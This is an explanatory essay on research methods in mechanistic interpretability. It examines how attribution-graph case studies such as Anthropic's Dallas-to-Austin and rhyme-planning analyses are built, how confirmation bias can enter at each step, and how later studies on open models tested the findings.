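# Case Studies in Mechanistic Interpretability and the Risk of Finding What One Expects

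## What a case study of a neural network's internals consists of

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from an automatic training process. A large language model has billions of weights, and its developers can print out every one without knowing how the network gets from a question to an answer.

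Much of the field's evidence comes from case studies, which are detailed investigations of one behaviour, component or prompt. Researchers choose what to study because it looks informative, not at random. They often begin without a fixed hypothesis, study the network's activity until a pattern stands out, and publish the pattern as an account of how the network works. But a network has so many parts, and they are so open to interpretation, that a researcher with a plausible idea may find support for it even if it is false.

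A short example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains every stage of a case study. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial language model that the AI company Anthropic had released in October 2024. When given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training text. Both would produce the same answer, so the researchers had to look inside the model to find out which had happened.

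Choosing this prompt already involved judgement. Anyone who knows American geography knows what the middle step should be, which makes the case easy to follow but also means that the researchers knew what they might find. The case is also not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one case, with no claim about how common it is.

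### A more readable copy of the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. The MLP's units are called neurons. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining a model neuron by neuron is not very informative.

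Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that seems to stand for one recognisable property of the input or output, such as the word "Dallas" or the idea of a capital city. To get them, the Anthropic team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. The transcoder receives the same internal activity as the MLPs and learns to reproduce their outputs. Its training minimises a sum of two terms:

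reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The first term grows when the copy is inaccurate, the second grows when many features are active at once, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives what the team calls a replacement model.

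Human judgment affects even the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for at most a few hundred per token because early trials at that level had produced results they could interpret.

The copy is imperfect. The Haiku transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts. To correct the copy for a single prompt, the researchers take the attention patterns directly from the original model and add an "error node" wherever the features fail to account for its activity. The patched copy then gives exactly the original's outputs on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may compute them differently. The error nodes also have no interpretation.

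### Drawing the graph and cutting it down

From the patched copy the researchers compute an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt of which features influenced which others and the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. An arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, these influences simply add up. To take invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature receives 3 units from "Dallas" features and 1 from everything else, then three quarters of its input came from "Dallas". The price of this convenience is that the graph shows what information moved between tokens and leaves out why the model moved it.

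Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. An algorithm ignores the signs of the arrows, scales the ones entering each node so that they sum to 1, and collects them in a matrix M. It then adds up influence over paths of every length:

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Here M contains the one-step influences, M² contains the two-step ones, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. The algorithm keeps the nodes that together carry about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the arrows that carry about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows.

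The pruning calculation is mechanical, but Ameisen and colleagues set its cut-offs by hand. They call the cut-offs arbitrary and say they chose them to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that a person can read. For one prompt about an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 shrank the graph from 236 nodes to 27. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph explains, fell from 0.87 to 0.58. For the Haiku case studies, the team tagged some nodes of interest to protect them from removal, then pruned the graphs again. A node in one of these published graphs might therefore have been removed in the last round if the team had not tagged it.

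### Naming features and merging them

The remaining features have no labels, so the researcher has to interpret them. They look at the snippets of text on which a feature is most active, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and sometimes its neighbours in the graph. Features close to the input are easy to label because they respond to particular words. Features close to the output are also easy because they push the model towards a particular next token, and they get names like "say Austin". The abstract features in between, such as "Texas", are harder. Using the neighbours as a clue is reasonable, but a researcher who does so is likely to give a vague feature between "Dallas" and "say Austin" the label that fits their explanation.

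The Anthropic team could check its labels for arithmetic features, because it could run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature was active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when they worked from text examples alone. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The label "Texas" can't be checked against every possible input in this way. One of the features that Lindsey and colleagues found in the Dallas case responds to text about law and government in Texas. They judged that the legal part had little to do with the feature's role in this prompt. That is probably right, but it means the label depends on a judgement about what the feature does in this prompt as well as what it responds to.

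The researcher then manually merges features that seem to play the same role into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that respond to similar text, sometimes those with similar effects on the output, and sometimes those with similar connections, "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". Researchers' expectations can influence the result more easily here than at any other step, because they choose the grouping partly to suit the claim and then use it to illustrate that claim. The team tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered every grouping they needed. They describe the process as somewhat subjective and leave readers to decide whether the groups make sense.

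Other researchers have since tried to automate this step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, say that all earlier circuit tracing relied on "ad-hoc human interpretation". They group features by calculation instead, though they still choose the number of groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group the features. For 97 of 100 Dallas-type questions put to Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, the language model produced a group for the intermediate state or country. This makes it hard to dismiss the "Texas" group as one team's invention. But the language model had the question and the three most likely answers while it sorted the features, so it too could work out what the middle step should be.

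### The circuit, with its shortcut

In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, and "capital" features excite "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin", which raises the probability of the answer. This is called a circuit, which means a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues also found positive connections that run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, with no "Texas" in between. They conclude that genuine two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. The popular version of the result, in which the model first works out Texas and then looks up its capital, leaves out the shortcut.

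It is also unclear how much of the shortcut comes from Claude and how much from the transcoder. Since one feature can write to every later layer, the transcoder can skip steps that the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, where a transcoder confined to single layers revealed a chain of seven steps and the cross-layer version merged them all into features at the first layer. A 2026 conference paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, shows that in a toy network whose true computation is known, the transcoder can rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits and still match the network's behaviour. So the direct path from Dallas to Austin could be a memorised association or several steps that the transcoder combined. If anything, this strengthens the evidence for the "Texas"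 step, because it appeared in a tool that tends to hide intermediate steps.

### Interfering with the model

Everything so far describes the replacement model. To test whether Claude also works this way, the researchers used interventions, in which they changed Claude's internal activity and measured the effects.

Lindsey and colleagues began by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced activity in "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" reduced activity in "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These results agree with the diagram. The researchers relied most on the changes in the final answer, because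 some of the effects between groups follow automatically from how the experiment works.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is by far the best evidence in the case study. Random damage to a network might well stop it from producing "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it produce the capital of the particular state the researchers had inserted. They had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not redraw the groups to suit the result. They still had some freedom in how they intervened. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc", often use strengths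 well above a feature's normal activity, and typically try a range of layers and keep the one with the largest effect. And although the swap shows that the "Texas" features matter to the answer, the direct shortcut may still contribute to it.

### Exploring, confirming and expecting

Scientists in many fields distinguish exploratory research, which looks at data to find hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated before anyone saw the data. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath make a similar distinction between interpretability methods that generate hypotheses about a model's internals and methods that test them. Attribution graphs generate hypotheses. In the same review, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen describe these graphs as "execution traces", records of how a model handled one prompt, which don't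 directly show how it stores facts in general.

In the Dallas study, the graph was exploration, and the swap came closer to confirmation because the two-step account predicted "Sacramento" before the model produced it. But Lindsey and colleagues did not formally preregister their hypotheses by putting them on record beforehand. They also made no blinded comparison, in which the people judging the results would not know which answer the theory predicts.

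Those safeguards exist because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. It can affect even honest researchers, because there are usually several defensible ways to choose a threshold, label or grouping, and a researcher who expects "Texas" will see the choices that produce "Texas" as the sensible ones.

There is good reason to think the Dallas result is broadly right. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the same prompt to another open Google model, Gemma-3-4B-it, and used a different tool, a "lens" that translates the model's activity at each token and layer into a ranked list of words. They too got "Sacramento" when they replaced "Texas" with "California" at the token "Dallas". Across 40 such swaps between American states, the model gave the new state's capital 92 per cent of the time, and random changes never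 worked.

But "Texas" was also readable at the last token of the prompt, shortly before "Austin" appeared there, and the model was not using this second "Texas" to find the capital. When Zahedi and colleagues made the same swap there, the model answered "California", and across all the American pairs it gave the new capital at most 8 per cent of the time. Anyone relying on the map of words would have taken this for the step at which the model turns the state into its capital. How could the researchers or their readers tell a mechanism from a plausible but wrong explanation?

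## Whether to begin without a hypothesis

A researcher could guard against a plausible but wrong explanation by writing it down before looking inside the network, together with a result that would refute it. This would have been simple for the Dallas prompt, because the middle step was easy to guess. Most of what a language model does is harder to explain in advance. Someone who wants to know how a model recognises a joke has to either test a hypothesis they have little reason to believe or examine the network without one.

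### The case for looking first

Olah and Jermyn, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, defend the second option in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that most researchers learned their habits in mature sciences, where those habits make sense. Physicists with a gravitational-wave detector, for example, already know which few explanations are worth considering, so they can test general relativity against a specific rival by choosing a measurement for which the two theories predict different results.

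Interpretability researchers have no such list of hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn compare their position to that of a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain where the Sun gets its energy. Nobody had thought of nuclear physics, so even a perfect experiment could only have helped the physicist choose among wrong answers. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "features" are the right thing to look for. On this view, their first job is to find out which hypotheses to consider.

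Olah and Jermyn then argue that a single number is a poor guide to such a search, because it can separate two known hypotheses but rarely suggests a third. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each has eleven points, and all four have the same averages, almost exactly the same spread, the same correlation (0.816) and the same best-fitting line. Their graphs look very different. The first is a loose scatter around a line, and the second is a smooth curve. The third is a perfect line with one stray point, and in the fourth all but one of the points have the same horizontal position. Someone who saw only the statistics would miss these differences and think the datasets were identical.

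Researchers can also carefully measure the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn complain about papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it with error bars and many line plots. All the rigour goes into the measurement, but the weak point is whether the metric tracks the property. They suspect that such papers are popular partly because results presented in a standard format are recognisable as science and therefore easy to defend.

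Their own team had made this mistake with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a close relative of the transcoder in the Dallas study, except that it learns to reproduce the same activity that it reads. Its sparsity penalty is usually proportional to each feature's activation, so it also weakens the features that ought to stay on. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues describe an attempt to solve this with a different penalty:

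(A/B) × tanh(B × x)

Here x is the feature's activation, and A and B are constants. Tanh rises steadily at first and then levels off at 1. For a weak activation, the penalty is about A × x, the same as the usual one. For a strong activation, it stays near A/B however large x becomes, so the penalty no longer pushes x down during training.

The team judged its autoencoders by how few features were active at once and by how much of its performance the model kept when the autoencoder's copy replaced the real activity. The new penalty improved the trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin, but the researchers found the features much harder to interpret. Too many were active too often, some more than 10 per cent of the time. The average number of active features doesn't reveal this, because it can stay low while a few features are on constantly. After trying many settings, the team gave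 up on the penalty.

This is good evidence for looking at features, although the diagnosis came from measuring how often each feature was active. A team that measured this from the start would have caught the problem without reading any features but, as Olah and Jermyn argue, it would have had no particular reason to do so until the features looked wrong. Anthropic's researchers repeated the warning that April in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where they publish their work. They wrote that training loss is an imperfect guide to how useful features are, so someone still has to inspect them.

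Anthropic later returned to the tanh penalty, without explaining why, in an improved recipe for training sparse autoencoders (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). The set-up had changed in other ways, and each feature now had a learned threshold below which it stayed off. Inspection had exposed a real fault in the 2024 autoencoders, but it had not shown that the penalty was a bad idea in general.

### The comparison with biology

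The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) defend this approach on different grounds in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that researchers should study a complex trained network much as biologists study an organism, because the network's internal organisation emerged in training rather than by design. They recommend strategies from the life sciences, such as recognising patterns, breaking a function into smaller ones, finding the parts responsible and manipulating them.

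Their main example is a study by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers used a program to generate images that strongly activate each neuron in the first five layers, then sorted the neurons into families. One family seemed to respond to curves. This gave the researchers a hypothesis to test and a rival explanation to rule out, since the neurons might have responded only to a few particular curved objects. They showed the network artificial curves and found that neither fill nor colour mattered. Later they set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how the original worked. Its responses closely resembled those of InceptionV1.

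Kästner and Crook consider this reconstruction a severe test, meaning one the account would probably have failed if it were false. They also warn that researchers who rely too heavily on visualisation are prone to confirmation bias. Their defence therefore covers exploration that leads to tests, and wouldn't extend to a study that stopped after sorting the neurons into families.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also describe researchers as naturalists studying a complex system, yet they make falsifiability part of their definition of the field. They point out that interpretability researchers, unlike naturalists, can measure everything in the network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. This removes a common excuse for leaving an exploratory finding untested, since a palaeontologist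 may wait decades for a second skeleton but an interpretability researcher can often run another hundred prompts the same afternoon.

### The case for a hypothesis first

Leavitt and Morcos made the opposite case in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), four years before Olah and Jermyn. They argue that interpretability relies too much on intuition, and that intuition about networks is unreliable because people form it in two or three dimensions.

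Their example is the bell curve. In one dimension, values cluster around the middle. Suppose we draw 10,000 values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and treat them as the coordinates of one point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. That point will almost certainly be between 97 and 103 units from the centre, although most people would expect it to be much closer. A cloud of such points is hollow, like a soap bubble. The activity inside a language model is also a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a researcher's mental picture of it could be badly wrong and still feel obvious.

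Attractive pictures add to the problem because they make people feel they understand, whether or not the pictures are accurate. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite it.

They compare inspecting such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people describe an inkblot and reveal more about themselves than about the ink. Inspection also adds researcher degrees of freedom, the choices of data, measure, threshold and stopping point that can change a result. Nobody can look at enough pictures to cover every model, input and setting a general claim would apply to.

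The "sentiment neuron" shows that a neuron's striking behaviour can be a poor guide to its importance. In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a single neuron, in a network trained to predict text, that tracked whether the text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos recount that two years later Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it. This doesn't prove the neuron was useless, since other neurons may have carried the same information.

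Leavitt and Morcos conclude that researchers should state specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and they grade example hypotheses from very weak to strong. They also ask researchers to quantify their methods and to "question their wow", becoming more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. They count Olah's papers from 2017 to 2020 among the work that bases its claims only on pictures or other qualitative properties. The hand-built curve circuit, which answers much of this criticism, came out in 2021.

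A later complaint is that interpretability lacks the safeguard that makes loose methods tolerable in the rest of machine learning. Someone with a bad idea for an image classifier finds out as soon as they measure its accuracy on a standard set of images. Interpretability has no standard measure of how well someone has understood a network, so a bad explanation can attract followers for years. Jonas and Kording (2016) showed a similar problem in neuroscience by applying the field's usual tools to a simple microprocessor whose design is completely known. They got plausible-looking results that missed how the chip works. Their tools included removing parts and watching what broke, so doing more experiments is not enough unless those experiments can tell the right explanation from the wrong ones.

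*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of the reader, who can't tell from one qualitative claim whether a researcher has found a mechanism or "fit a story to noise". It proposes setting numerical standards before the analysis. It argues that fixed standards need not prevent discoveries, since three of the project's most useful results came about because an idea had clearly failed. One was that, late in training, a quick method for estimating the effects of interventions gave estimates that tended to run opposite to the measured effects. The project began with a tiny network that had learned only an algorithm, which probably made it easier to say in advance what success would look like than it would be for a model's handling of a joke, where few people could do so.

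The field has improved by Leavitt and Morcos's standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is better than the intuition-building they criticised. Many interpretations still lack clear criteria for success or failure.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Both papers use saliency maps as a cautionary example. These maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision, but they can look impressively detailed even when most of the detail comes from the image itself.

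One compromise is to explore first and test afterwards, as Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, advises. He divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and writing up the results. During exploration, he recommends aiming only to learn as much as possible in the time available, and closely studying a single prompt is a good way to do so. In his experience, beginners often get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis while they are still exploring.

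Nanda sets a higher standard once there is a hypothesis to test. Researchers should then rely more on numbers, look for boring alternative explanations and try to disprove the hypothesis. Any case studies should be a random sample, or at least include several examples, because people unintentionally pick examples that favor their hypothesis. The exception is an existence proof, which needs only one good example.

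In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda describes three ways he works. Sometimes he has a guess and runs experiments to confirm it. Sometimes the experiments go so well that he gets nervous and tries to prove himself wrong. Sometimes he is confused, so he plots things and follows whatever looks interesting. He credits this third approach with his biggest insights.

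The interviewer objected that Nanda recommends hypotheses and also tells people to be ready for surprises. Nanda replied that hypotheses help with this, because a researcher with no expectations has trouble noticing when something is surprising. Nanda wants people to be able to come up with several explanations in five minutes, while remembering that all of them are probably wrong. Having several matters because a researcher with only one is likely to check whether each result fits it, when it is more useful to ask which explanation fits the result best.

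Nanda's work on the board game Othello shows how useful a surprise can be. Other researchers had trained a network to predict moves and wanted to know whether it kept track of the board. They used probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. A linear probe, which uses a single direction in that activity, could not distinguish black pieces from white ones. More complicated probes could, so the network seemed to store the board in an unusual way. Nanda found that linear probes work well if they are trained to identify the pieces of the player whose turn it is. The network predicted moves for both sides, so "mine" and "theirs" were more useful categories for it than black and white. Those roles swap every turn, so a direction that corresponds to black on one move corresponds to white on the next.

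The original test was quantitative and falsifiable, yet it led to the wrong conclusion because it used the wrong categories. Running it more carefully would not have fixed that. But Nanda's idea became convincing because it was also put to a test it could have failed.

Other guides also put exploration first. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a guide to experiments with algorithms, recommends exploratory research when people know too little to form a good hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use, as with the second "Texas" in the Dallas prompt.

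The weakness of the staged approach is that the researcher decides when one stage ends and the next begins. Nanda says that people move back and forth between stages and that a lack of scepticism doesn't feel like anything, so a researcher can easily believe they are testing an idea when they are still collecting examples of it.

### When exploration has to end

Most of the current disagreement is about timing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recommends a fixed limit on exploration. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. At the end of the period, the researchers look for a "proxy task", an objective task on which their insight should make a measurable difference. If they can't find one, they should drop the project or extend it at most once.

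A proxy task can be as simple as a prediction about what an intervention will do, but the result shouldn't be stated purely in interpretability terms. One group the team supervised was studying why models make things up when it came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model recognised a person or place. The features looked meaningful, but better evidence came from changing them, which could make the model invent facts about things it didn't know or decline questions it would normally answer.

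The Google DeepMind team's strictness comes from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they copied a model's activity with a given number of active features. Much the same measures had misled Anthropic over the tanh penalty. The DeepMind team came to a similar diagnosis, that better scores had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. Olah and Jermyn's remedy was to look at the features, while the DeepMind team tried using the autoencoders and found that they did poorly on several tasks.

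Jack Lindsey, who led the Dallas study, prefers longer and freer exploration. According to the DeepMind team, his group at Anthropic takes an interesting question and tries everything it can think of until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking the result but not for guiding the search. One of his projects began with the question of what the "Assistant" is, the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to it. Only then could they ask whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate. With a two-week limit, they might have stopped before finding it.

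The DeepMind team accepts that this works for Lindsey. His group gets early access to new models that hardly anyone has examined, so there is plenty to find, and it has good judgement about what to pursue. The team doubts that many other researchers have these advantages. This seems right, but the rule is hard to apply because people who are wasting their time also tend to trust their own judgement. No controlled comparison supports either policy. Two weeks is the team's target, and successful explorations are the ones that people hear about.

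What researchers may publish before they finish testing is a separate question. Olah and Jermyn think some observations can stand on their own because they show a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the measuring method. They call this the signal of structure. Leavitt and Morcos argue, in effect, that proving that something exists rarely shows whether it matters to the network. Both can be right about the same finding. The sentiment neuron did track sentiment, and a paper could responsibly have reported this without claiming that the network depended on it.

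Anthropic's solution is to publish early and ask readers to treat the notes in *Circuits Updates* like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. This warning is justified, because two of the notes in the February 2024 edition now begin with a statement that the team's views changed the following month. Publishing them still did some good, because other groups could learn from the failed tanh experiment without repeating it.

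*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems' behaviour rather than their internals, recommends that researchers state which analyses were exploratory and which tested a hypothesis, and judge exploratory findings by different standards. Researchers should also disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, since they may have settled on one because it produced the expected result. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of their own success rate is useful for the same reason, because without it a reader of the Dallas study would have no idea how many graphs had made no sense.

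## From single observations to recurring patterns

In the Dallas study, the researchers found the obvious middle step. In the same paper, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry, and the result contradicted their guess. Other researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in more than twenty open models, so the poem is a good case for examining what conclusions a single example can support.

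### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have improvised, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led to it.

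According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected it to improvise because training teaches a language model to predict one word at a time. They thought the graph would contain two parallel paths that met at the last word of the line, one ensuring that the word rhymed and the other that it made sense.

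Important features were active on the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then activated "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

To test whether the newline mattered, the researchers weakened the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. Adding "green" was the more informative part of the experiment because the researchers could do it at any token, whereas the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only on the newline and so could not be weakened anywhere else.

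The researchers also checked whether the planned rhyme affected the words leading up to it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features excited features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is harder to explain as improvisation than a change of rhyme alone, because the model also changed the earlier words.

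Finally, the researchers added a "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of 25 isn't a whole number, so the figure presumably covers 50 trials, one for each word in each poem. After the line "There once was a bot named Claude", the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". One published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which makes sense if the feature represents the animal and not just the word, but leaves some doubt about what counted as a success.

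The 70 per cent figure means that the model will usually write towards a word that researchers have put on the newline. It doesn't measure how often the model puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have no features for some of the planned words, or that the model may not always plan, but the graphs can't distinguish between these explanations.

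### What the surprise is worth

The researchers expected to find improvisation, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the newline features. They had also worked out what improvisation would look like in a graph, so they could tell they had found something else.

But this protection ended once they noticed the features. After that, planning was their working hypothesis, and they chose later interventions with it in mind. Researchers can quickly come to favour an idea that first surprised them. A model that plans is a more exciting discovery than one that doesn't, and researchers are more likely to follow up and publish exciting results.

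Readers also have only the researchers' word for what they expected. Lindsey and colleagues believe their case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this answer subjective. I wouldn't dismiss it, because they also reported experiments that could have supported improvisation but didn't.

### The same question in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) described the original evidence as "a small number of persuasive examples" and tested the idea on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activity at one token over 85 lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. They then added 1.5 times this difference at the same token while the model wrote a second line.

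When they did this at the last word of the first line, the rhyme changed in every model. When they did it at the newline, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, but the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. If researchers change a model's record of that word from "sick" to "pain", a model that improvises will also end up rhyming with "pain".

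Their better evidence comes from the middle of the line. They removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete the remaining text. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been leading toward that rhyme. When they repeated the test on lines written under steering, the model produced the new rhyme about as reliably.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, got a less favourable result from a similar test on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen also worked on the original study.) Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the steered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen also traced up to 100 couplets per model and found that the larger models typically began the second line with little planning and, near its end,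 drew the rhyme sound from the first line. This is close to the improvisation Anthropic had expected from Claude.

The same Qwen models do plan in easier cases. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan task by task, which would make the claim "language models plan ahead" too broad.

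Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether a model has information about the coming rhyme at the newline and whether it uses that information. With probes, they could read the rhyme from activity at the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the most effective layer, although the estimate rests on five pairs of prompts and the 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect.

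So in most of these models, as at the second "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, a researcher could read information that the model didn't use there. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran the original position-by-position experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Steering again worked at only one position, but that position was always at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and never at the newline. Randomly chosen features also tended to have their largest effect at the end, though that effect was much smaller. This would be expected if a change has the most influence next to the output. A single effective position is therefore weak evidence of planning unless it is also far from the word it controls.

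Jacopin then had the models write a whole line and added a word at the newline before it. In one set-up the added word became the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, and the rhyme hardly changed. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the added word and keeps the poem's rhyme. These experiments used features chosen for the words they promote, so they might have missed a more abstract plan. Jacopin therefore replaced all the activity at the newline in Gemma 2 2B with activity from a poem with another rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily explain.

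The claim about the newline holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku in some poems and for a couple of Gemma models, but fails for most of the other models that researchers have tried. These failures don't refute the result for Claude, which is a different and probably much larger model.

### Patterns across many graphs

The poem also contributes to a broader claim. After studying many graphs, Lindsey and colleagues published a list of recurring structures, including the storage of important information on newlines, full stops and other punctuation. They report "several instances" of this and describe two. One is the poem, and the other is a study of harmful requests, where features for a harmful request were often active on the newlines after the user's message. They also cite two similar findings by other groups, involving commas and full stops.

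The list also includes the "default" circuit, which is active unless something switches it off. It again has two examples, but both come from one study of why models make things up. In one, features for the "Assistant" character excite features for being unable to answer, so the model declines by default until it recognises what the question is about. When Anthropic's researchers activated "known answer" features, the model quite consistently said that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, played chess. This result strongly supports this default circuit, but it is very little evidence that such circuits are common.

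Lindsey and colleagues make their boldest claim about parallel paths, which they found in almost every prompt they investigated. Besides the Dallas shortcut, they describe a question about Michael Jordan's sport, where one path led from Jordan to basketball and another promoted sports in general. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit.

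The transcoder may have produced some of these by merging several steps into one connection, as it may have done with the Dallas shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it makes long-range connections much more prominent. This does not explain the addition case well, because the two paths there calculate different things. A proper count would have to distinguish these two kinds of case. Researchers could draw prompts at random, decide beforehand how strong a path must be to count, and build each graph with both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They would then block one path in the original model and check whether the other still contributed to the answer.

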